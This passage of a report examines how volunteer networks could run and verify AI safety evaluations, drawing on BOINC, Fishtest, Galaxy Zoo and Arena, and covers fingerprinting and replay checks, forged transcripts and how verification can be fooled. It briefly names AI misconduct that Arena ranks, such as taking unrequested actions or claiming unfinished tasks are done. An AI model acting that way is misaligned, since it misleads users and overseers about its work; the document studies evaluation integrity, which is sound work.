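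The coordinator still has to repeat the work, or have another machine repeat it, to know what the hash should be. Honest machines must also produce exactly the same intermediate steps, since even a small rounding difference changes the hash. The method is therefore compatible with homogeneous redundancy but not with comparison within a tolerance. This requirement could be a major obstacle for language models, which may give different outputs on different hardware. Fines are also hard to impose on volunteers. A project can take away credit, but a new account has nothing to lose unless its owner pays a deposit.

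Belenkiy and colleagues suggest bounties as well. The coordinator gives several people the same job and pays extra to anyone whose correct answer exposes another's false one. This gives members of a group that has agreed to cheat a reason to betray the others. The team found that accuracy would decline gradually even if only 1% to 10% of participants were reliably honest. Voting systems designed to withstand malicious members typically need more than 60% to be honest.

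### When many of the machines are unreliable

Ordinary voting needs many copies of each task when a large share of results are wrong. If each machine is right only 70% of the time and all the wrong answers match, it takes 19 copies for the majority to be right 97% of the time. A coordinator can reduce the average to 14.2 copies by stopping as soon as one answer has the ten votes it needs to win.

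In 2011 Brun, Edwards and colleagues, in *Smart Redundancy for Distributed Computation*, proposed stopping when one answer is far enough ahead. Their method, iterative redundancy, works as follows in this example:

1. The coordinator sends out four copies. If all four agree, it accepts the answer, because the chance that they are right is 0.7⁴ ÷ (0.7⁴ + 0.3⁴), or about 97%.
2. If three agree and one differs, the lead is only two, so it sends out two more copies.
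3. It continues until one answer leads by four.

Only the size of the lead matters, so a vote of 106 to 100 is as convincing as a vote of 6 to 0. Each vote on one side cancels an equally reliable vote on the other. The coordinator doesn't need to know how reliable the machines are, because it can require the same lead for every task. In this example, the method uses an average of 9.4 copies, about half as many as ordinary voting.

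Brun and colleagues tested iterative redundancy with BOINC on 200 computers around the world, which they programmed to return a wrong answer 30% of the time. Other faults reduced the computers' real reliability to between 64% and 67%. Iterative redundancy gave the most reliable results for a given amount of computing. Across different levels of reliability, it was between 1.6 and 2.8 times as efficient as ordinary voting. Its main disadvantage is delay, because the coordinator often has to wait for one round of results to determine whether another is needed. In simulations, the average task took 1.4 to 2.8 times as long. This would hardly affect a large survey, where machines can work on other prompts in the meantime.

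These computers were far less reliable than the ones Kondo and colleagues studied. At an error rate of 0.2%, the first two copies nearly always agree, and either method takes about twice as much computing as no checking. Iterative redundancy would be most useful in a network under attack, as long as most machines still returned correct results. If most machines return the same false answer, more votes only make the coordinator more confident in it.

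### Work that is cheap to check

The best defence against false results is to choose work that is slow to do but quick to check. Factoring a large number is slow, for example, but anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the factors together.

Testing a very large number for primality could take a month. When the test showed that a number was not prime, it usually did not find a factor that would make the result quick to check, so another volunteer had to repeat the whole calculation. *Certifying Giant Nonprimes* (Hoffmann, Hubáček and colleagues, 2023) explains that PrimeGrid and GIMPS, another prime-hunting project, have replaced the second run with a mathematical proof. By November 2026, PrimeGrid was using these "fast proof tasks" in many of its searches, with one task for each candidate instead of two.

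The test consists mainly of squaring a number millions of times in a row. To prove the final result, the volunteer also sends the number reached halfway. This splits the claim into two shorter ones, one for each half of the squarings. The checker then uses a random number that the volunteer could not have predicted to combine them into a single claim half as long as the original. Each repetition halves the length again, so after about 25 rounds, a claim covering 31 million squarings shrinks to one that the checker can test with a single squaring.

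The proofs that the projects adopted catch hardware faults, but for some numbers a malicious volunteer can construct a false proof that has a good chance of passing. Hoffmann and colleagues designed a version that blocks this attack for one family of numbers. For the largest known prime in that family, making and checking the proof would take about 23,000 multiplications, 1,341 times fewer than repeating the test. The proof would be about 102 MB, which is manageable on a home connection.

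The proof covers only claims that a number is not prime. Claims to have found a prime are so rare that the projects can repeat the test every time. A testing pool could likewise rerun every alarming result and only a sample of the reassuring ones. That would protect it against false alarms, but the sample would have to be large to stop volunteers from hiding alarming results.

### What the checks cost in computing

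The defences differ greatly in how much computing they need for each useful result. A network with no checks needs 1 unit.

| Defence | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies, and a third if they disagree | About 2 | Colluders may hold both copies |
| Adaptive replication that duplicates one job in 20 | 1.05 | Cheats can build a good record first |
| Ringers as 10% of work units | 1.11 | They rarely catch occasional or selective cheating |
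| Balanced distribution with a 50% chance of detection | 1.39 | Most tasks still have only one copy |
| Iterative redundancy when 30% of results are wrong | 9.4, compared with 19 for ordinary voting | It fails if most machines collude |
| Hoffmann and colleagues' proof | Less than 1.001 | It works only for one kind of calculation |

A small pool may not need to limit duplicate runs. Running every prompt twice in the survey of 1,000 altered models described earlier would add about three and a half nights and $180 of electricity. For a job of that size, duplicating everything is simpler than tracking each machine's reputation, and it catches false results even from machines that have earned trust.

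## Can AI evaluation results be checked the same way?

Replication works when machines that run a task correctly return the same result, or results close enough for a validator to match. Language models often don't meet this condition, because two volunteers can run the same model on the same prompt, follow every instruction and still send back different answers.

### Why honest machines disagree

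Much of the difference between runs is deliberate. A language model scores every possible next token, and the software picks a token partly at random, with more randomness at a higher temperature setting. The model may therefore refuse a request in one run and answer it in the next.

Setting the temperature to 0, as AuspexAI does, removes the random choice, but answers can still differ because computers round as they add, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. GPUs split long sums into pieces, and the split depends on the type of GPU, the software and the batch size, which is the number of requests the GPU handles together.

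Adding the same numbers in the same order always gives the same answer. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results each time (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*). But a busy server groups each request with whatever others arrive with it, so the batch size changes, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) identifies these changes as the largest source of variation. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at temperature 0 produced 80 different outputs.

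When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after that token can then change too. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experiments with 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size. Scores on a mathematics competition varied by up to 9%, and reasoning models' answers diverged within about 100 tokens on almost every problem.

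Cooper's team also traced some mismatched answers to the date, which Llama 3.2's standard template inserts into the prompt. When a set of runs continued past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts got different answers on different GPUs for that reason alone. Volunteers in Tokyo and California have different dates for most of the day, so a coordinator should use the same date in everyone's prompts.

A validator can allow for a small difference between two numbers, but there is no obvious tolerance for two paragraphs that start to differ at the tenth word. It could compare grades instead, such as "refused" and "complied", but it would discard the rare results that safety testers most want. If a model gives a dangerous answer to a prompt once in 1,000 attempts, a correctly performed second run will fail to reproduce a true report of that answer 999 times out of 1,000.

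### Fingerprints of the model's internal numbers

With an open-weight model, the checker can feed the prompt and the volunteer's answer into a trusted copy of the model and test whether that copy could have produced the answer, without generating a second one. Models process existing text three to five times faster than they generate it, according to Karvonen and colleagues, so a check takes 20% to 33% as much compute as the original run. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) puts the figure at about 1%, but a pool would be safer budgeting for 20% to 33%.

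Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, compare the model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers produce as they process text. The method has three steps:

1. Once every 32 tokens, the volunteer's machine finds the 128 largest values in the last layer's output. Large values suffer least from rounding.
2. It packs them into a fingerprint of 258 bytes and sends this with the answer. A 500-token answer needs about 4 KB of fingerprints.
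3. The checker runs the same text through its own copy of the model and compares the values.

A computer stores each of these numbers as a set of digits and an exponent that gives its size. TOPLOC rejects the answer if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the digits are too far apart on average. In honest runs, at most 20 exponents differed between A100s and RTX 4090 gaming cards, and at most 28 differed when the software varied. A hidden instruction to praise tacos changed at least 67 exponents, and using a different model changed at least 125. The test made no mistakes in these experiments, but Ong and colleagues warn that it may be less reliable with slightly retrained models and with 8-bit compression.

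TOPLOC has a more serious weakness for safety testing. It shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it. A volunteer could write a dangerous answer, run the real model over it and return a valid fingerprint. This takes some computing, which would put off someone trying to avoid work but would do little to deter someone who wanted to embarrass a developer.

### Replaying the random choices

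Karvonen and colleagues' Token-DiFR closes this gap by controlling the randomness. Common software for running models adds random noise to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A number called the seed determines all of that noise. If the coordinator sets the seed, the checker can recreate the noise and work out which token the volunteer's machine should have picked. For each token, it calculates:

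margin = (s_c + T × g_c) − (s_v + T × g_v)

Here c is the checker's choice, v is the volunteer's choice, s is the model's score for a token, g is the noise, and T is the temperature. The margin is zero when the choices match, which happened for more than 98% of tokens on honest machines. It is small when rounding changes the choice between nearly tied tokens, and usually larger when something is wrong. The checker averages the margins over many tokens.

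This average could distinguish a model compressed to 4 bits from the original within 300 tokens, with an AUC above 0.999. (AUC measures how well a test separates two groups, from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.) Detecting compression of only the model's working memory to 8 bits was harder and typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The standard test could not reliably detect a temperature change from 1.0 to 1.1 on one model when honest runs came from a mixture of GPUs. Running the same model in a different program also produced deviations as large as those from compression, so a pool should require all its volunteers to use the same software.

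The test can also detect a wrong seed within a few hundred tokens. Without this check, a volunteer could run a prompt 1,000 times and submit only the most alarming answer. The right model would have produced every answer, but only one run would have used the assigned seed. Shared seeds would also let a network such as AuspexAI test models at their normal temperature and still check the answers.

Short answers are still hard to check, since a refusal may be only 20 tokens long. Karvonen and colleagues' second method, Activation-DiFR, compares compressed activations and can detect 4-bit compression from two tokens, but like TOPLOC it can't show what generated the text. The coordinator would have to combine the evidence from many refusals, or rerun some of the refused prompts itself with the same seeds.

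### Making results match exactly

If honest machines produced identical bits, a coordinator could compare hashes, and Belenkiy and colleagues' method of hashing the intermediate steps would work for language models too. Thinking Machines Lab wrote software that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and the model that had given 80 different outputs then gave the same one in all 1,000 runs. However, this makes models run more slowly. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) puts the loss of speed at about 61.5% in the original version and 34% after the SGLang team improved it, while *IsoMoE* (2026) reports losses of up to 52% for Llama 3 models on H100s.

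That software still gives different results on different types of GPU. Cooper and colleagues' ReproFuse also fixes the order of additions across GPU types. For a model's linear layers, the large multiplications that account for most of the computing, it produced identical results on three generations of NVIDIA data-centre GPUs. The team left the rest of the model unchanged, so complete answers could still differ.

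Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, recorded the conditions of each run instead of changing the software. Two runs gave identical results when they had the same GPU type, weights, software versions, batch size and division of the model between GPUs. Cankaya also wrote a program that imitates a GPU's rounding on an ordinary processor, so a checker doesn't need the same GPU as the volunteer. The program reproduced a small model's calculations from four kinds of NVIDIA data-centre GPU, none of them a gaming card.

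A home machine that handles one prompt at a time always has a batch size of one, which keeps the record simple but is slower than handling several together. Compressed models need more care because some of the software for running them adds numbers in whatever order they arrive, so results vary even on the same card. Cankaya found that one compressed copy of Qwen3-8B gave repeatable results with one piece of software but not with another. Since many home cards can hold only compressed models, the pool should choose the software for its volunteers.

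| Method | What the checker needs | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| TOPLOC | The weights and the volunteer's fingerprints | Text that a person wrote and the real model then processed |
| Token-DiFR | The weights, the seed and the rules for choosing tokens | Very small changes, especially across mixed hardware |
| Exact replay | The weights and a full record of the hardware, software and batch size | Tampering with models whose results never repeat exactly |

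### What replaying costs

Each of these methods needs a trusted machine that can run the model. For the survey of 1,000 altered models described earlier, with 10 million answers and 5 billion tokens, generating all the answers on rented H100s would cost $2,200. Replaying them all on rented H100s would cost roughly $430 to $720 at Karvonen and colleagues' speeds, so checking everything would use up a good part of the saving from volunteers' machines.

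Spot checks take much less compute. Cankaya calculates that if 0.1% of answers are false, a random sample of 3,200 has a 96% chance of including at least one false answer, however large the survey. Replaying 3,200 answers would take about five minutes on an H100, plus the time to load the models. But with 0.1% false, a survey of 10 million answers would contain 10,000 false ones, and the coordinator would have found only a few. It would have to trace those to particular volunteers and replay everything else they had sent.

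Volunteers could also do the replaying, but they might skip the work, because when cheating is rare, a checker who always reports "correct" is nearly always right. VeriLLM therefore gives checking jobs the same format as ordinary ones, so volunteers can't tell which kind their machines have received. It also requires checkers to submit samples of the model's internal numbers. The system can send a disputed result to a new group of checkers. Its security depends on most checkers in the whole network being honest.

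In *TensorCommitments*, Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues (2026) try to avoid the second run. The machine that runs the model commits to its intermediate results with a short cryptographic tag, and the checker asks for proof of a few of them. On Llama 2, this added 0.97% to the time needed to run the model, and checking took 0.12% of that time. The checker could use a computer without a GPU. However, Baser and colleagues warn that the commitment checks do not establish where an output came from.

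### Transcripts from closed models

Karvonen and colleagues' methods don't work on a closed model, because outsiders don't have its weights. With donated access, a volunteer sends the prompt from their own account and forwards the model's reply. An API reply generally has no signature that an outsider could check, so an outsider can't rule out that the volunteer wrote it.

Model equality testing looks for statistical signs of this. The coordinator buys answers to a set of prompts from the company's official API, collects a volunteer's answers to the same prompts, and tests whether the two groups differ more than two groups of official answers would. *KBF* (2026) also uses the official API as a reference, to audit resellers. *AgentProv* (2026) proposes a similar test based on which of several equivalent tools a model picks, since that choice should depend less on the exact wording of the prompt.

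Such a test could expose a volunteer who sent every prompt to a cheaper model. It is much weaker against someone who passes on 999 real answers and invents one, because its power depends on how many answers are false. *CertClaim* (2026) notes that a legitimate change, such as a new hidden instruction from the provider, can look like a substitution. Someone who knows the test may also be able to fool it, and *API-TAIL* (2026) cites work showing that model fingerprints can be faked. The coordinator also has to pay for the official answers, which reduces the savings from donated access.

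Cryptographic records of web sessions can show more directly where a response came from. In a normal secure connection, the volunteer's computer and the company's server hold the same secret keys, so the volunteer could forge a record afterwards. TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, divides the volunteer's side of the keys between the volunteer and an independent notary, so the volunteer can't forge the server's messages alone. The notary can confirm where the text came from without reading it, and the volunteer can redact private details such as a password.

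This takes extra computing and data for every request, and someone has to run a notary that won't collude with volunteers. The record shows only that an answer is genuine, not that it is typical. Because the coordinator does not control the company's random seed, a volunteer can ask the same question 1,000 times and submit the worst answer with a valid record.

Companies could easily solve the forgery problem by signing their models' replies. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) rejects signed receipts because the company signing them might be the one cheating. But in a donated pool, the more immediate concern is that volunteers might forge replies, and a company's signature would be good evidence that they hadn't, although it wouldn't show which model the company had run.

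Song's own system addresses that problem with a zero-knowledge proof, which lets a company prove facts about a computation without revealing the model's weights. The company publishes a cryptographic commitment to its model and later proves that a reply is consistent with it. One proof for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters took 450 seconds of GPU time. At the default settings, a company could also replace almost half the tokens in a reply and still pass, which is far too lenient for a test of whether the model refused. Lowering that share to a tenth would require about 6.6 times as much computation.

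A pool could not introduce this system without the company's help. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 defences for AI services and found that customers could not, on their own, adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against a provider.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a sealed part of a computer's hardware. Even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change what happens inside, and the hardware can issue an attestation, a signed statement of which program it ran. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a pilot by the non-profit OpenMined with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic. A researcher wrote a test using mock data, and both sides approved the code. The model and the test questions then went into an enclave on an H100 GPU, where neither side could see the other's material,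 and only the results came out.

The pilot was very small, using GPT-2, a model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's private models and five rows of a biology dataset in place of AISI's questions. The process took 28 minutes. Transferring the files and running the test took 71 seconds, and the participants spent most of the remaining time agreeing on what to run, even though they were all on the same call.

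Enclaves therefore suit a company and an institute that negotiate a few important tests. They are less useful to a pool of volunteers, because the company has to put its model into the enclave and home graphics cards generally don't support enclaves. Users must also trust the hardware maker and whoever checks the attestations. Without an enclave, a tester has less assurance. EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, used OpenMined's software to let an outside tester search a private collection of more than 200,000 training documents, but left for future work a way to prove that such a search runs as promised and on the right data.

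A volunteer might still run the program that sends API requests in a small enclave on an ordinary processor. The attestation would show that an approved program had received the reply from the company's server. If the program forwarded each reply before the volunteer could read it, picking out the alarming ones would also be much harder. But few volunteers are likely to have suitable hardware and the patience to set it up.

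### Sending every request through the coordinator

The simplest solution is for the coordinator to send all the requests and record the replies itself, so volunteers never handle the results and can't alter them. Volunteers could pay into a shared account or, if the company's terms allow it, let the coordinator charge requests to their own accounts.

Either way, donating access is then equivalent to donating money, because the coordinator could buy the same requests and the volunteers' computers and labour add nothing. The pool also loses a possible advantage of having many accounts, which is that a hundred volunteers may look like ordinary customers. A company could easily recognise a single account that sends 100,000 test prompts and treat it differently. For most tests, reliable records probably matter more than avoiding recognition, but a pool might keep a few unannounced accounts to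 compare the answers.

### When real failures are rare

Suppose volunteers run 100,000 tests on a model that truly fails 100 of them, and 1% of the other runs come back with invented failures:

invented failures = 1% × 99,900 = 999

genuine share of reports = 100 ÷ (100 + 999) ≈ 9%

If 99% of the network is honest and the other 1% reports false failures, a model that fails 0.1% of the time appears to fail about 1.1% of the time. Only about one in eleven of the reported failures is genuine.

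The coordinator can correct much of this, because every reported failure comes with an answer to read. Reading 1,099 answers at two minutes each would take about 37 hours. If the model is open-weight and the coordinator assigned the seeds, replaying all the answers takes a couple of minutes on an H100 and should expose nearly every invented answer.

With a closed model, the coordinator has to check a reported failure by repeating the prompt and seeing whether the model fails again. If a prompt that caused a real failure produces a dangerous answer half the time, ten more attempts have a 99.9% chance of reproducing it. Making ten attempts for every report adds only 11% to the original number of requests. But if a prompt causes a failure once in 1,000 attempts, the coordinator needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it again. Doing that for every report would take 3.3 million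 requests, 33 times as many as the original survey. For failures this rare, a trustworthy record of the first answer is the only practical evidence.

A false pass is harder to find because it looks like the other 98,900 or so passes. Random mistakes do little harm here, since a 1% error rate would hide only one of the 100 true failures. Deliberate hiding is worse, because colluders who handle 20% of the runs and report every failure as a pass would hide about 20, and no one would have an alarming transcript to investigate.

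The coordinator can catch volunteers who hide failures by using ringers that reliably make the model fail. A volunteer who hides every failure will get the first ringer wrong. With closed models, the coordinator has to keep checking that these prompts still work, because the company may fix the flaw, and an honest volunteer who then reports no failure would seem to be cheating.

### When someone profits from the result

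People who cheated on SETI@home wanted credit and mostly did not care what the telescope had recorded. In AI testing, a developer may want its model to look safe, a rival may want it to look dangerous, and an investor may have bet on either outcome. Any of them could pay for the real model, run every test properly and change only the results that matter, so rules that just make cheating more work than honest testing won't stop them.

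Someone who controls a small share of the accounts can reverse a close comparison. Suppose model A passes 710 of 1,000 tasks and model B passes 700, and someone who wants B to win controls 2% of the accounts. Those accounts receive about 20 tasks for each model. If they report all of A's as failures and all of B's as passes, A loses about 14 passes and B gains about 6. The published scores are then about 696 for A and 706 for B.

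Statistical tests also become less reliable when an opponent can study them. Karvonen and colleagues compressed a model and adjusted its temperature until its average score on a simpler test matched the original's. The simpler test was then little better than chance at detecting the compression, but Token-DiFR still detected it. A pool can therefore have some confidence in replayed results from open-weight models, even when volunteers have money at stake. It should not use volunteers' transcripts to rank closed models if the gap between them is smaller than one group could plausibly create. It should also finish its checks before announcing any result, because a trader may be able to profit from a false headline within an hour.

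### Keeping the test questions secret

Honest volunteers can cause a different problem by leaking test questions into training data. A volunteer might post an amusing answer without realising that this exposes the test. A company that wants a better score might collect leaked questions on purpose.

Random assignment makes leaks more likely over time. If 100 volunteers share 1,000 questions and each question goes to two of them, every volunteer sees 20 in the first round. If the coordinator reshuffles the questions for each new model, a volunteer will have seen about 22% of the test after 12 models and about half after 35. Giving volunteers the same 20 questions each time avoids this and narrows the source of any leaked question to two people, but it also means a dishonest volunteer can falsify the same questions every time.

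Another option is to write new questions for each model, release them on the day of testing and publish them afterwards. A leak then does little harm, and outsiders can inspect the whole test. But writing 500 prompts at 15 minutes each would take 125 hours. At an assumed $50 an hour, that is $6,250 per model, or $62,500 a year for ten models. Agent tasks that take an expert days to build would cost far more. Results would also be harder to compare between years because each model would be given a different test.

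The coordinator can instead keep a random tenth of the questions private and run those itself. If a model scores 90% on the shared questions and 70% on the private ones, either the shared questions have leaked or someone has altered the results. For a programme that costs $35,600 per model, the private tenth would cost about $3,600. With only 100 private questions, however, a gap of less than about nine percentage points could easily be due to chance. If the model is closed, the private questions still reach the developer's servers the first time anyone uses them, and no arrangement among volunteers can prevent that.

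The coordinator could also send sensitive questions only to volunteers whose identity it has confirmed and who have signed an agreement. University laboratories might accept these terms, but many people who would leave a computer running overnight would not. If most of the tests need secrecy, the pool may end up with a few dozen vetted members, and renting machines would probably be less trouble than managing them.

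## Have volunteers kept independent testing going before?

Volunteers have independently tested chess programs since the mid-2000s, and the work has not needed many people. The Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) rank programs by playing them against each other on the testers' own computers. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, thanks six active testers, the person who wrote the scripts that process the results, and a chess programmer who had taken over hosting the lists.

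By May 2026 CCRL (2026) had collected 1,961,809 games by 2,782 programs for its list of fast games. At about six minutes a game, that is 22 years of continuous play. CCRL turns the results into Elo ratings, the system that human chess players use. The gap d between two ratings predicts the stronger side's average score, with a draw counting as half a win:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A program rated 44 points above its opponent should therefore score about 56%.

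The testers own different computers, so CCRL has rules to keep the games comparable. Each tester measures their machine's speed with a standard program and adjusts the time limit, so a machine half as fast gets twice as long. Chess programs must use a neutral set of opening moves instead of their own, and they may not learn from one game to the next. Two programs normally play 30 games against each other. CCRL generally tests only publicly available versions.

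Volunteers don't need a developer's help to run these tests. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, is free and open-source. When version 19 came out on September 5, 2026, Banks scheduled its first CCRL matches for the same day. Stockfish doesn't lead every list. In a variant of chess with shuffled starting positions, a program called Reckless was eight points ahead of Stockfish 18, although the margin of error was about as large as the gap.

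### How Fishtest decides when to stop

Stockfish's developers have had their own volunteer network, Fishtest, since 2013. It tests the developers' own changes, so it is not independent, but it shows that donated machines can sustain software testing for years. According to Stockfish's *Welcome to Fishtest*, a volunteer's computer downloads the current program and a proposed new version, plays them against each other in the background and uploads the results.

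Most changes make very little difference, so it takes a lot of games to tell whether one is an improvement. Fishtest saves games with a sequential test, which checks the evidence as results arrive and stops once it is strong enough. The evidence is a running total called the log-likelihood ratio (LLR):

LLR = sum of ln(chance of the result if the change helps ÷ chance if it doesn't)

Suppose there are no draws and the new version wins either 55% or 50% of its games. Each win adds ln(0.55/0.50), or about 0.095, to a running total, and each loss subtracts about 0.105. The change passes if the total reaches 2.94 and fails if it falls to −2.94.

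Those bounds follow from the error rates. *Stats and bench on Stockfish development site*, a forum discussion, describes a 5% risk of passing a useless change and a 5% risk of rejecting a good one, which gives ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. When the test reaches a bound, the results are 19 times as likely under one assumption as under the other. If the new version's true win rate is 55%, the test takes about 530 games on average. A test with a fixed number of games would need about 1,080 for the same error rates.

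Fishtest's actual test, described in Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics*, also allows for draws. It scores games in pairs, with five possible results (from two losses to two wins), which takes substantially fewer games than scoring each game separately.

A change normally has to pass a second test with longer games, which cuts a useless change's chance of getting through from 5% to about 0.25%. Developers could still resubmit a useless idea until it passed by luck. With five attempts, it has a 23% chance of passing the first test at least once. Stockfish's *Fishtest faq* therefore sets a general limit of four or five tries.

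A change to Stockfish in August 2026 shows how much testing it can take to detect a small difference. Developers had trained the chess program's neural network with a method that used fewer resources, and they wanted to check that the program had not become weaker. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260819-1620* (2026) records that the new version failed a test of 376,800 short games, winning 97,403, losing 98,082 and drawing the rest, a deficit of only 679. The new network ran more slowly but judged positions better, and the developers adopted it after it passed two tests with much longer games. UK AISI's agents likewise did better with larger token budgets.

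An AI testing pool could use the same method to save on API charges. Suppose it wants to know whether a model gives harmful answers to 1% or 3% of a large set of prompts, and sends the prompts in random order. Each harmful answer adds 1.10 to the running total, and each safe one subtracts 0.02. About 145 safe answers in a row would be enough to choose 1%. On average, the test would take between 200 and 290 prompts, compared with roughly 490 for a fixed-size test. The pool would get a decision between the two rates but not a precise estimate of the failure rate, and it would need a different test for much rarer failures.

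### Why chess is so cheap to test

By November 2026 Fishtest had played more than 10.3 billion games and used over 20,900 years of processor time, or about 64 seconds per game. If a processor core costs three cents an hour to rent, a game costs about a twentieth of a cent. The average rollout on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard cost $1.84, roughly 3,500 times as much. At $1.84 per game, the failed test of the new network would have cost $693,000.

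Volunteers can also leave at any time without losing much work. Their computers report results after every eight games, so someone who switches off loses four games on average, or about two minutes' work in a typical test. Interrupting an AI rollout loses much more work.

Faulty machines are fairly easy to spot because the difference in performance between the two versions should be about the same on every computer. Fishtest calculates how far each machine's results deviate from the average and marks large deviations in yellow or red. A machine repeatedly marked red may need attention. This check would work much less well for rare AI failures. If a model fails on 1% of prompts, 37% of honest volunteers who run 100 prompts will report no failures, so a volunteer who hid them would not stand out.

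Fishtest still depends on people continuing to donate. The Stockfish project called reliable testing resources "key for the progress of the engine" when it announced version 17.1, and asked readers for hours or days of processor time when it announced version 19. Donors can see the benefit, though. Stockfish gained 120 Elo points in Fishtest's first year, and anyone can download the improved program. Volunteers for independent AI tests get no such reward, since a good test may only confirm that a model is as safe as its developer said.

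### Classifying galaxies by vote

A chess game has a definite result, but somebody has to judge whether an AI model's advice is dangerous. Galaxy Zoo, which started in 2007, shows how a project can combine the judgements of non-experts. Volunteers answer simple questions about the shapes of galaxies in photographs. *Galaxy Zoo* (2011) reports that each galaxy in the first version received at least 20 classifications, and 38 on average.

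The project keeps the proportion of votes for each answer, so astronomers can see where people disagreed. It can also give less weight to volunteers who are often out of step with everyone else. Willett and colleagues (2013), in *Galaxy Zoo 2*, give an example where 70% of volunteers choose answer A, 20% choose B and 10% choose C. A volunteer's consistency is the average of the share who agreed with the answer they chose and the shares who also rejected each of the others:

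consistency of a vote for A = (0.7 + 0.8 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.80

consistency of a vote for C = (0.3 + 0.8 + 0.1) / 3 = 0.40

The scientists average these scores over all of a volunteer's answers, reduce the weight of people with very low averages, and recalculate the vote shares. They go through the votes three times in all. Very few people lose any influence. In *Galaxy Zoo* (2016), which covered Hubble telescope images, the most consistent 95% of volunteers kept full weight and the bottom 1% had almost none. Anonymous volunteers were about as consistent as those who logged in, perhaps because nobody has a stake in how a galaxy is classified.

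A few volunteers still distorted the results. *Galaxy Zoo DECaLS* (2021) found that about 1% of volunteers kept reporting an artifact (a flaw in the image), in some cases for every galaxy. That answer skipped the remaining questions and brought up the next picture, so the authors suspected that these volunteers just wanted to see a lot of galaxies. They could also answer very quickly, which gave them an outsize effect on the totals. *Galaxy Zoo* (2025) attributes the problem to the shortcut in earlier versions and concluded that its own volunteers' votes did not need weighting. A pool that asks people to grade AI answers should likewise make sure that "refused" isn't the quickest way through the queue.

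Volunteers can agree and still be wrong. According to the 2025 project, distant galaxies are more likely to look smooth because the pictures lack detail, and more votes on the same picture would not correct that. Volunteers could also agree on a wrong AI answer because it sounds expert. If 37 people find a chemistry answer convincing and one chemist spots that it is nonsense, consistency weighting would count against the chemist. Judging an AI answer would also take much longer than classifying a galaxy. If 38 people spent two minutes on each of 1,000 answers, they would spend a total of 1,267 hours.

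### Ranking AI models by vote

Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena and now Arena, compares AI models by public vote. It began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. A visitor types a prompt, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer before the site reveals the models' names. The site combines the votes into ratings that work much like Elo ratings in chess.

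Visitors to Arena donate prompts and judgement rather than computing power, and in return they get free use of leading models. This has attracted far more people than appeals for spare processor time. Yang (2026), in *AI评测平台Arena完成2亿美元B轮融资*, reports Arena's claim of tens of millions of visits a month. BOINC, which runs on donated processor time, has about 25,000 volunteers. Arena's visitors also write varied, realistic prompts that a small team would struggle to invent. But their votes only record which answer they preferred, and people may prefer a confident mistake to a cautious correct answer.

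Hiding the models' names gives limited protection against cheating, because a model's style or its answer to a trick question may reveal which one it is. If a model has won 2,500 of its 5,000 contests, another 100 dishonest wins would raise its rating by about seven points, which could change its place in a close ranking. If the site drew pairs at random from 100 models, that model would appear in one contest in 50, so a cheat would have to go through about 5,000 contests to add those wins. A program with many accounts could do this more easily than a person.

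The best-known criticism of Arena concerns developers rather than voters. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that some companies could test several private versions of a model and withdraw the scores they did not like, under a policy that Arena had not disclosed. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4. Choosing the highest score favours luck as well as quality. If 27 identical versions each received 1,200 votes, the highest-scoring one would appear about 20 points above its true rating, unless Arena collected fresh votes after the choice. Fishtest limits retries to prevent this kind of inflation.

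The paper also found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8% of Arena's data, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit laboratories. Arena showed their models to users more often and quietly removed other developers' models, which then stopped collecting votes. The researchers trained models on different proportions of Arena data while keeping the total amount of training fixed. A moderate amount of the data produced a relative gain of up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test in a similar style, but helped little on other tasks. Arena's organisers disputed the analysis and said that developers who submitted fewer models for testing had not been treated unfairly. That is a reasonable defence of private testing, but not of publishing only the best score.

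Arena no longer depends on university research money. It began selling evaluations to AI developers and other businesses in September 2025, and Constantin (2026) reported in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* that by June this service was bringing in revenue at a rate of $100 million a year. In October Arena raised $200 million from investors at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Volunteers' votes have therefore kept a testing organisation going, but it is now a business that sells services to some of the companies it ranks.

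In October, Arena also began ranking models on alignment. Yang lists three kinds of misconduct that it counts: taking actions the user did not ask for, attributing a statement or fact to the wrong source, and claiming to have finished an unfinished task. Ordinary users may be well placed to notice the last, since someone who asked for a program can try to run it. They would be much worse at noticing a subtle security flaw in the program.

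### Public red-teaming events

At the DEF CON hacking convention in Las Vegas in August 2023, more than 2,000 people tried to make eight companies' language models misbehave. The event showed that red teaming could attract a crowd, but it lasted only a few days and relied on access the developers had agreed to provide.

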